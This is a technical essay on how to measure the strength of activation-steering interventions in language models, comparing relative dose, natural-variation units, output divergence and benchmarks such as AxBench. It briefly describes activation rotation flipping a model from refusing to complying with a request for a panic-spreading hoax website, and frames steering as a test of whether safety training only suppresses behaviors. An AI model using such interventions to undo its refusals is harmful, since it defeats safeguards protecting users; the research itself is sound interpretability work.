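# How to measure the size of an activation intervention across layers and models

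## What an activation intervention is and what a unit of size must do

An activation intervention changes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input text and its output, while the model is running and without changing its weights. Researchers use these interventions to control a model, for instance to make it flatter its users less, and to find out whether some pattern in the activations causes a behavior or merely accompanies it.

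An activation intervention can be too weak to matter or strong enough to reduce the output to gibberish, so anyone who reports one has to say how large it was. The field has no agreed way to do this. Some papers give a raw multiplier, and some compare the length of the change with the length of the state or with the state's ordinary variation. Others count the directions they edited, or measure how far the output moved or how many benchmark points the model lost.

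### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a series of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports steering experiments on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 3,584 numbers and 28 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any layer therefore equals the token's initial vector, called its embedding, plus the output of every component so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running sum, one at each token position, is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts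 the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Before either component does its work, the model normalizes the stream. In a simplified version of the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, one layer looks like this:

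m = h + Attention(Norm(h))

next h = m + FeedForward(Norm(m))

Recent models usually normalize with RMSNorm. It divides h by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant (Vu and Nguyen, 2025, *Angular Steering*). For a toy stream of two numbers, h = (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), about 3.54, and the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13) before multiplying by the constants. A stream of (6, 8), twice as long, gives the same result. Attention and the feed-forward network therefore respond to the stream's direction and not to its length.

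Length still matters because the layer adds its output to the unnormalized h. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 turns the stream by about 27 degrees, while adding it at right angles to a stream of length 50 turns the stream by less than 6 degrees. Since the stream tends to lengthen with depth, the same vector usually turns it less in later layers than in earlier ones.

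### Adding, removing, rotating

The most common intervention adds a vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in the residual stream that pushes the model toward a behavior, and α is the steering coefficient, the raw number that multiplies v. A negative α pushes the model away from the behavior. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way when the patient objects that it was probably stress. Adding a vector for standing by one's assessment should make the chatbot less likely to back down.

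An experimenter can also take a direction out. Let d be a vector of length 1. The dot product d·h measures how much of h lies along d, and subtracting that much leaves none:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this operation vector rejection. It is also known as directional ablation. It has no coefficient to choose, and the size of the change at each token depends on how much of the component was present.

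Rotation, the method of Vu and Nguyen, turns the activation within a plane. Pick two perpendicular directions of length 1, d and e, and call the part of h that lies in their plane P. The intervention swaps P for a vector of the same length at a chosen angle θ from d, which *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) writes as

h′ = h − P + ‖P‖(cos θ · d + sin θ · e)

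The turn leaves the total length and everything outside the plane unchanged. Vu and Nguyen regard removal and addition as special cases of a turn when lengths are held fixed, with removal ending 90 degrees from d and addition turning by less than 180 degrees.

The toy stream makes the differences visible. Let h = (3, 4) again and let d = (1, 0).

| Intervention | New state | Length of new state | Length of the change |
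|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Add 2d | (5, 4) | 6.4 | 2 |
| Remove the component along d | (0, 4) | 4 | 3 |
| Rotate to 90 degrees from d | (0, 5) | 5 | 3.2 |

Removal and rotation leave the stream pointing the same way here, so the next component receives identical input in both cases. Yet the two changes differ in length. (The states do drift apart afterwards, since the component adds the same output to streams of length 4 and 5.)

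Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the stream. In the table, the cosine between h and d rises from 0.6 to 0.78 while the length rises from 5 to 6.4. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers that saw only the activation's direction did nearly as well as those that saw all of it, while classifiers that saw only its length stayed near chance. But length did matter for fluency. When they rotated activations strongly toward a concept, allowing a modest increase in length cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by up to a factor of 1.8 and hardly changed the intended effect. The experiments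 cover only one relative depth, three quarters of the way through each model, so the factor may differ at other layers. Addition still changes both direction and length at those layers, which makes an added vector hard to describe with one number.

### Where a steering vector comes from

Most steering vectors are differences between averages. In Raj's version, each example is a prompt with two answers, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the residual stream at the answer's position in a chosen layer, subtracts the record for the second answer from the record for the first, and averages the differences over all examples. Raj used 900 examples for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 204 for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), and built a separate vector at every layer.

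Suppose each activation has two numbers. Answers with the behavior give (2, 1) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 1), and answers without it give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, (2, −1), and its length is about 2.24.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts Activation Addition, which uses a single pair of prompts, with Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs and so cancels much of what is peculiar to any one of them. The steering vector can also be the weights of a trained classifier, or the main axis along which the differences vary.

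With all of these recipes, the length of v depends on the examples, the layer and the method, so a steering coefficient can't be interpreted without the vector it multiplies. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues list the most likely next tokens at α = 200, while the coefficients in Raj's experiments run from −2 to 2. We can't tell from these coefficients alone which interventions were larger, or by how much.

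Sizes are also confusing to compare because interventions are applied in different places. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add their vector at every position of the prompt in their main experiments. Others add a vector only at the last token, and some intervene at many layers at once. A size stated for one position at one layer doesn't show which positions and layers were changed, so a careful report has to list them separately.

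### Comparing outputs: KL divergence

Some units are based on the model's output instead of its residual stream. They compare two probability distributions over the next token, P before the intervention and Q after it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability under P.

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

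The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "yes" and "no", and an intervention moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which comes to 0.365 − 0.139, or 0.226. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; in base 2 the same divergence is 0.326 bits.)

Swapping P and Q gives 0.311, so a paper has to state which direction it used. The divergence is also far from proportional to the shift in probability. If "yes" had fallen only to 0.85, a sixth of the original drop, the divergence would have been 0.011, about a twentieth of the original divergence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They show that near α = 0, the model's prediction error on that data grows with the square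 of α. In such a model, the increase in error is exactly the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after steering.

Off-target KL is this divergence from before the intervention to after it, averaged over prompts unrelated to the behavior under study.

### What a unit has to do

Developers train models not to do certain things, but the training may suppress a behavior without removing what produces it. Barez and colleagues raise this worry about both safety training and unlearning (training meant to make a model forget). One possible test is to intervene on the activations and look for the restoring dose, the smallest intervention that brings the behavior back to a stated rate. A small restoring dose presumably means the training removed little, while a large one means it may have removed more. A removal score would express this difference as a graded number. But restoring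 doses of 6 in one model and 40 in another can't be compared until the unit is defined for both.

A unit fit for that purpose should meet five requirements.

1. *It does not change when someone rescales the vector.* Doubling v and halving α leaves the intervention exactly as it was. Raw α fails at this first hurdle, and the length of the whole product αv clears it.

2. *It means the same at another layer and in another model.* Raj rescaled all the behavior vectors at a layer to a common length, which made α comparable within that layer. It did not make α comparable between layers or models, because the scale of the residual stream differs too. There is a weak and a strong way to read this requirement. On the weak reading, the same calculation makes sense everywhere. On the strong one, equal sizes also produce equal effects, and that takes experiments to establish.

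3. *It applies to different kinds of intervention.* Removal has no coefficient, and the angle of a rotation has no obvious counterpart when someone edits ten directions at once. A test for restored behavior should be free to try whatever works, so its unit has to cover additions, removals and rotations alike.

4. *It grows steadily with strength.* Angles fail here, since a full turn ends where it began. When Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for a hoax website meant to spread panic, the model refused with its activations at 20 degrees, complied at 200, and at 300 again called the request unethical and offered something harmless. Measures of output can stall as well. In their experiments on eleven models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that prediction error on ordinary text rises as α moves away from zero and then levels off. The reason lies in the normalization. Once αv is much longer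 than h, the normalized stream is little more than the direction of v, and the output hardly depends on the prompt. A larger α then changes almost nothing.

5. *One can measure it without looking at the target behavior.* If the size of an intervention were the amount by which it changed the behavior, then every intervention that restored the behavior to the same rate from the same starting point would have the same size. The restoring dose would be true by definition and would say nothing about how well the training had worked.

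Even if one unit met all five requirements, the others would not be redundant, because the five units in use measure partly different things. The fraction of the activation's length and the multiple of its natural variation measure how far the intervention moves the activation. Rank, the number of independent directions that an intervention can change, measures how complex the edit is. Off-target KL and lost capability measure its side effects.

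These answers can differ greatly for the same edit. Adding one fixed vector changes only one direction, the lowest rank an intervention can have, even when α is large enough to drown out the prompt. Raj therefore uses three of the units together, reporting each intervention's length relative to the residual stream, choosing its strength under a capability budget (a cap on benchmark losses, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points), and comparing its effect with that of control directions matched for off-target KL.

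## Size as a fraction of the activation's own length

The relative dose (η) of an intervention is the length of the change it makes to the residual stream at a layer, divided by the stream's typical length at that layer. For example, adding a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 50 gives a relative dose of 0.2. Researchers use this measure because the same steering coefficient can make a large change at one layer and a negligible one at another.

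### Why raw coefficients fail

In 2023, interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, and measured the length of the residual stream at every layer. Through most of the network, it grew by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, the stream becomes about 3.7 times as long over 30 layers (1.045³⁰), so the relative dose of a fixed vector falls by the same factor. For example, a vector of length 10 has a relative dose of 0.2 where the stream has length 50. Thirty layers later, the stream has length 187 and the dose is 0.053. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, adding it turns the stream by 11 degrees at the earlier layer and by 3 degrees at the later one.

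The researchers favored normalization as the explanation. To write a vector that exactly cancels old information, attention and the feed-forward network would need the stream's original length, but they read a normalized copy and have no direct access to that length. They can more easily write new information at a larger scale, so that it outweighs the old. Even then, the growth had exceptions, as the stream got shorter with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

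Newer models show the same growth. Vu and Nguyen, who worked with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, describe it as exponential and say it makes coefficients hard to tune. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that activation lengths rise across layers in Gemma 2 2B on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Large coefficients hurt accuracy especially in early layers, as we would expect if the same coefficient produces a larger change relative to the activation's length there. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that lengths often grow by several orders of magnitude from the embeddings to the final layers.

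Coefficients also differ between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used coefficients from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The difference seems more likely to come from a much longer residual stream in Gemma than from the paper's main explanation, which is that the stored directions had length 1 in one model and arbitrary lengths in the other. The paper's steering formula divides each direction by its own length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the coefficient is the length of the added vector in both models.

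### An audit of 17 models

Using raw coefficients can produce what looks like a discovery. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To get a vector d for a concept such as Paris, they averaged the model's activations on a few sentences about Paris and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They then added d to the model's activations on neutral prompts and checked whether words like "Eiffel" became more probable.

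They began with a default procedure: leave d at whatever length it happens to have, use one coefficient and one relative depth for every model, and read off the probability of the first target token. Across the Qwen3 series, the effect grew at every step from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It looked as if steerability emerges with scale. (Steering researchers had not claimed this, as Wu and colleagues point out. The exercise shows what the default choices can produce.)

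The length of d, as a fraction of the length of the stream, ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the series, so the same coefficient moved the stream more than twice as far, relative to its length, in one model as in another. The fraction had no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3 show no steady trend with model size either, although they write in their methods that the stream lengthens as models get larger.

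They then changed three things:

- *Units.* They rescaled d to length 1 and multiplied it by c‖h‖, so that c is the relative dose.
- *Readout.* They measured how much the target words gained over the words of a matched concept, for instance Tokyo for Paris. A concept passed only if the Tokyo vector reversed the gain and random vectors failed to produce it.
- *Operating point.* They split 24 concepts into four groups, found the best of 15 combinations of layer and strength on three of the groups, and scored the remaining group at that combination.

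The table gives the results for Qwen3. The fixed operating point is two thirds of the way through the model at c = 1. The effect is the gain of target words over control words in log-probability.

| Parameters | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, selected operating point | Effect, selected operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
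| 4 billion | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14 billion | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

At the fixed operating point, larger models look harder to steer, the reverse of the first result. With selected operating points, steering works at every size and the trend is weak. The effect rises by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The slope isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes moderate slopes. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would need three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of 0.3. They add that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs and may differ in more than size.

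Wu and colleagues conclude that the trend appeared only when all three faults were present, so correcting any one of them removes it. To test this, they crossed two of the choices, raw or relative units and fixed or selected operating points, and found no significant slope in any of the four combinations. The slope was 0.22 (interval −0.02 to 0.62) for raw units at a fixed point and 0.31 (−2.87 to 4.05) for relative units at selected points.

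This test supports only part of the conclusion. All four combinations used the corrected readout, so the test shows that correcting the readout is enough, but not whether correcting the units alone would have been. Switching to relative units and selected points also didn't lower the estimated slope. The last interval is eight times as wide as the one in the main analysis. Wu and colleagues attribute this to using three prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most. The audit is good evidence against comparing models by raw coefficient, but weaker evidence that relative dose alone fixes the comparison.

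Steering also worked in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more. The effects ranged from 4.5 (3.0 to 6.1) in Llama 3.1 70B to 22.9 (18.5 to 27.1) in Gemma 2 27B. Wu and colleagues ran these models at reduced numerical precision, which seems to have made little difference, since the effect in Qwen3 32B was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at another. But they also searched fewer layers and strengths in these models, so they don't infer a trend from them.

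As the strength c increases from 0 to 8, the effect rises, peaks at a low or intermediate value, and then falls as the output degrades. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris vector at c = 0.2 put the Eiffel Tower into a fluent story about a woman drinking her morning coffee. At c = 0.35, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead found that the probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve, rising and then leveling off. The results probably differ because the two groups measured the effect differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the output expressed the concept, and a page that just repeats "Parisian" may well count as expressing it. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of target and control words, and the gap between them can shrink once the output breaks down.

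Because of the inverted U, testing only large doses could miss a small dose that restores a behavior. Every Qwen3 model did best at 80% of its depth, the deepest of the three layers tested, so a wider search might have found a better layer.

### Two formulas for relative dose

There are two ways to set the dose, and they differ in whose length they use. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the vector to each token:

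h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the steering vector divided by its own length. Every token receives a dose of exactly c, and a longer activation receives a longer vector. Raj instead adds the same vector at every steered position and divides by an average:

η = ‖αv‖ / r, where r is the mean of ‖h‖ over unsteered activations at that layer

Suppose half the activations at a layer have length 40 and half have length 60, so the mean length r is 50. Adding a vector of length 10 gives η = 0.2. Relative to their own lengths, the shorter activations receive a dose of 0.25 and the longer ones 0.167, for an average of 0.208. The layer formula always gives a value at or below the average dose per token, because short activations raise that average more than long ones lower it.

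For ordinary tokens the gap should be small, because the lengths of roughly normally distributed vectors cluster tightly around one value in a space with thousands of dimensions. Guda (2026) confirmed this pattern in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*.

The first token of the prompt can distort the average length. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces how this token's activation can grow to hundreds or even thousands of times the size of the others. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first has an activation of length 5,000 while the other 99 have activations of length 50. The mean is 99.5, so a vector of length 10 appears to have a dose of 0.10, although 99 of the tokens receive 0.2. If the first activation is a thousand times as long as the rest, the apparent dose falls to 0.018. Using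 the median fixes this, and so does leaving the first token out of the average, as the researchers who studied GPT2-XL did. The formula of Xenos and colleagues avoids the problem for all the other tokens, but if an experimenter also steers the first token, the formula adds a very large vector there.

A few very large coordinates can distort the length in the same way. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a largest single activation of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, against 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. According to the literature reviewed in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), such massive activations are nearly constant, so they add length that barely depends on the input. For example, a stream with one coordinate at 800 and a combined length of 100 in the others has a total length of 806, so a dose of 0.2 is a vector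 of length 161. If that vector lies in the other coordinates, it is longer than the part of the stream that varies with the input.

Much of this may come from the first token, and if so, leaving it out fixes both problems. An experimenter can check by recomputing r without the first token and without the few largest coordinates. If the dose changes a lot, the same η may correspond to quite different interventions in two models.

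### One measure for adding, removing and rotating

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with several others but could not use the same strength scale for all of them. For four methods that add a vector, they could try the same relative strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They wrote that the other three had "no directly comparable knob". Two of these, SEA and Linear-AcT, move the activation part of the way toward an edited version of itself, so their setting is a weight between 0 and 1. The third, Vu and Nguyen's rotation method, uses an angle.

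The settings can't be compared, but the resulting changes can. Any intervention turns an activation h into some h′, and the distance between them as a fraction of the original length is

s = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For an added vector of relative length c, the change has length c‖h‖, so s = c.

Removing a direction d of length 1 subtracts the component (d·h)d from the activation h. The length of that component is |d·h|, and dividing it by ‖h‖ gives s = |cos(h, d)|. In the earlier toy example, with h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), s is 3/5, or 0.6. Removal has no adjustable strength, so s depends on the token and has to be averaged over a stated set of prompts. For a random direction s is tiny, typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in a stream of 4,096 numbers. A few outlier coordinates can dominate the cosine, so the check on large coordinates applies here too.

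Rotating an activation h by an angle φ gives an activation h′ of the same length. The distance between them is 2‖h‖ sin(φ/2), so s = 2 sin(φ/2). *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect activations, uses the same formula. The formula assumes that the whole activation rotates. If only the part P in some plane rotates, as in Vu and Nguyen's method, s falls to 2 sin(φ/2) · ‖P‖/‖h‖. Their method also sets the final angle rather than the amount of rotation, so φ, and therefore s, varies from token to token.

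The fraction s also applies to the weighted methods, which replace the activation h with (1 − w)h + wT(h), where w is the weight and T(h) is the edited version. For these methods, s = w‖T(h) − h‖/‖h‖, so doubling the weight doubles the displacement.

Interventions that move the activation h by the same fraction of its length can turn it by different angles. Adding a vector at right angles to h turns it by arctan(c), removing its component along a direction turns it by arcsin(s), and rotating the whole activation turns it by 2 arcsin(s/2).

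| Displacement s | Turn from adding at right angles | Turn from removing | Turn from rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 11.5° | 11.5° |
| 0.6 | 31.0° | 36.9° | 34.9° |
| 1.0 | 45.0° | 90.0° | 60.0° |

The choice between removal, rotation and addition hardly matters at small doses, but it does at large ones. Removal can't exceed s = 1 and rotation can't exceed s = 2. Addition has no upper limit, but adding a vector at right angles to h always turns h by less than 90 degrees, and adding a parallel vector doesn't turn it at all. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that in a network whose layers ignore length, a parallel addition mainly makes the stream longer. Reporting the angle alongside s would identify these cases with little extra work.

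### Equal lengths, unequal effects

The main objection to relative dose is that it ignores direction. At each of 109 operating points, Raj replaced the learned steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same length. The learned vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random ones barely moved it. Effects also vary among learned vectors. In Qwen3 8B, at operating points that Wu and colleagues chose for all concepts together, the mean effect was 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstractions.

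It also matters whether a change turns the activation or only rescales it. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the two at equal length in Pythia-410M, a small research model whose activations have an average length of about 15 to 25. For a change of length 1, a relative dose of roughly 4 to 7%, turning the activation raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling it. The ratio fell as the changes grew, averaging 6.8 for lengths up to 5 and 1.7 for lengths of 10 or more, where both kinds of change had damaged the model about as badly as they could. But on a grammar test, rescaling did far more harm than turning. So we can't correct the dose for direction with a single factor, because the factor would depend on what we test.

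A defender of relative dose can reply that it is meant to measure the size of the push, not its effect. Using it to compare restoring doses would be circular if it measured the effect on the target behavior. A restoring dose is also the smallest that an experimenter finds after trying many directions, so the many directions that do nothing are not evidence against the unit. Relative dose does track one kind of side effect, the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text. Across Raj's interventions under a 3-point capability budget, that increase had a rank correlation of 0.82 with η.

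This reply works within one layer of one model, but it's less convincing between layers or models, where the strong reading of comparability requires equal doses to have equal effects. Raj held η at 0.20 to compare layers at different depths, but Wu and colleagues warn that scaling by length doesn't guarantee an equal functional dose. Srivastava and Kanan found in 16 models that the learned constants in RMSNorm, which multiply the stream after normalization, tend to grow with depth, especially before the feed-forward network. The same relative dose can therefore be a longer vector when it reaches a late feed-forward network than when it reaches an early one.

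An intervention's size relative to the activation's length is a poor guide to how much it disrupts the model. *Latent Undertow* reports that hitting a neighboring key in one word turns the activation at that position by 43 to 56 degrees and leaves its length about the same. The chord formula converts this to a displacement of 0.73 to 0.94, while the Paris vector that reduced Llama 3.1 8B to repetition had a displacement of only 0.35. The comparison isn't exact, because the typo directly changes one position and its influence fades within about ten tokens, while steering continues as the model writes. Still, models evidently tolerate large movements in some directions and break under small ones in others. Work on vision-language models has rejected relative dose in favor of natural variation. A separate argument against matching interventions by length is based on the Fisher information, which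 measures how sensitive the output is to each direction.

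## Size as a multiple of the model's natural variation along a direction

A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and we add a vector of length 5. Along the first direction, this is a shift of half a standard deviation, and the result resembles states the model produces on ordinary text. Along the second, it is a shift of five standard deviations, and the later layers have probably never processed anything like the result. The relative dose is the same in both cases, so those who measure size by natural variation think it is the wrong unit. They consider a change large if it exceeds the normal variation in the model's activations along the same direction.

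To measure size this way, one divides the length of the change by the direction's natural scale, which is how far the model's own activations move along it on real inputs. If an experimenter adds a vector of length L along a direction d of length 1, its size is one of the following:

- L/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of d·h, the activation's component along d
- L/m, where m is the largest value of d·h observed on some body of text
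- L/Δ, where Δ is the distance between the average activation with a behavior and the average without it

### Standard deviations, maxima and class differences

The best-known use of standard deviations is from 2023. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA 7B answer more truthfully. They worked on attention heads, the units that run in parallel inside each attention component and whose outputs a matrix then maps into the residual stream. For every head, they trained a classifier to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then changed only the outputs of the most accurate heads:

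a′ = a + ασθ

Here a is the head's output, θ is its truthful direction, and σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along θ, measured on true and false answers together. A head whose output varies widely gets a larger push than one whose output hardly varies, so all heads can use the same α. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The standard deviations determine only the relative size of the push at each head. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best α, which sets the overall size, and found it by trying many values. *IDEEA* (2026) still scales each head's vector in the same way.

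The maximum is easy to compute, but it depends on how much text is searched. If d·h is normally distributed, the largest of 100 values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of 10,000 about 3.9, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The dependence can be much stronger if d·h is near zero on most text and very large on a little of it.

Many papers use the third scale, the class difference, without presenting it as a unit. When the steering vector is a difference of means and nobody rescales it, α counts class differences. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' definition, for example, α = 200 means 200 times the distance between the average states with and without the concept. The "raw" units in the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen were also class differences, and they objected that the same coefficient gives a different relative dose in each model. A defender of natural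 variation would reply that the relative dose should differ, since a model that separates the two classes more widely needs a larger push to get from one to the other. The audit doesn't settle the disagreement, because Wu, Zhao and Chen found no significant trend with model size in either unit when they tested the choices in combination.

Multiplying an intervention's size in class differences by the discriminability index d′ gives its size in standard deviations, where d′ is Δ divided by the standard deviation within a class. A push of one class difference moves an activation by half a standard deviation if d′ is 0.5, when the two classes overlap heavily, and by four standard deviations if d′ is 4. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that behaviors with a higher d′ respond more reliably to steering.

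An intervention's size in standard deviations depends on whether the standard deviation is taken within one class or over both classes combined. With equally many examples in each class, the combined standard deviation is √(s² + Δ²/4), where s is the standard deviation within each class and Δ is the difference between the class means. For d′ = Δ/s = 4, this is 2.24s, so an intervention of size Δ counts as 1.8 standard deviations instead of 4. It can never count as more than 2, however far apart the classes are. Li and colleagues combined true and false answers, which probably made little difference because the two groups overlapped heavily.

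Natural scales also apply to removing a component, which can be a surprisingly large intervention. Suppose d·h has an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. Deleting the component sets d·h to 0, which moves a typical activation by ten standard deviations. Setting d·h to its average instead usually moves the activation by less than one standard deviation. Both operations erase the component's information about the input, but only deletion takes the model far outside its normal range.

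### AxBench

The largest test of steering by multiples of the maximum is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. It tests the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B, at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts per layer, ranging from rental services to C++ syntax. Another language model wrote examples that express each concept. Methods that need training data learned each concept from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

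Most of the steering methods produce a direction w of length 1, and the intervention is

h′ = h + (f · m)w

where m is the largest activation along w in a separate set of examples and f is the steering factor. A factor of 1 therefore adds as much of the direction as the model showed at its most extreme on those examples.

For each concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues drew ten instructions from a standard set and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering factors. GPT-4o mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

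score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the whole score zero, so repeating the concept's name while ignoring the instruction earns no points. Five of the ten instructions were used to pick the best factor for each method and concept, and the other five to score it.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
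|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting means putting a request for the concept before the instruction. ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to detect the concept and steer toward it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and later label each one with the concept it seems to represent.

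All three activation methods did better at the earlier of the two layers. The two layers were tested on different sets of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both sets within each model, so the later layer's concepts were probably not harder. Scaling to each layer's maximum and then choosing the best factor for each concept did not make the two layers equally easy to steer.

As the factor grew, the instruction score fell steadily for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones. So the same multiple of the maximum can be past the concept score's peak at one layer while the score is still rising at another.

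AxBench's scores do not measure how small an intervention is. Wu, Arora and colleagues pick the best factor for each concept, so a method that needs 0.4 times the maximum and one that needs 40 times the maximum get the same score if their answers are equally good. In one sample, they asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while steering it toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With ReFT-r1 at a factor of 0.2, the model compared natural selection to a playground, and the judge gave the concept a 0. At 1, the model described a vibrant meadow and received a 1. At 1.2, it wrote about picnics and laughter and left out natural selection. The sparse autoencoder also received a 1 for the concept, but at a factor of 4.

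These are single answers, so the exact thresholds mean little. But a restoring dose would be such a threshold, the smallest factor at which the concept score reaches some fixed level. One could compute it by reanalyzing the answers from experiments like AxBench's. It would then matter that a factor of 1 is a different length for each method, since each has its own direction and maximum.

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested whether the source of the maximum matters. They had taken the maximum for sparse autoencoders from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features. When they computed it from their own examples instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter, because the search for the best factor compensates for most of the difference between the two maxima. If one maximum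 is twice the other, half the factor gives the same intervention. A restoring dose stated as a fixed multiple of the maximum would double if the maximum doubled, because no search would adjust it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also tried clamping, which Anthropic's researchers often use. Clamping sets a feature to f · m instead of adding f · m to it, so the size of the change depends on how active the feature already was. The average score fell to 0.088. Small and large factors had much the same effect, raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score, a trend the researchers call odd. The factor is therefore a poor measure of size for clamping, and one would have to measure the change itself.

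### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench concluded that sparse autoencoders steer worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the features had the wrong labels, so they relabeled them using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. A feature that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best-matching features per forum and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32.

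With labels from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, which was about 0.6 on this model. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. The features still scored below prompting, so the paper's full title, which claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, overstates its results. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which suggests that some of the gain came from simpler concepts. But simpler concepts can't easily explain why the features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept score alone.

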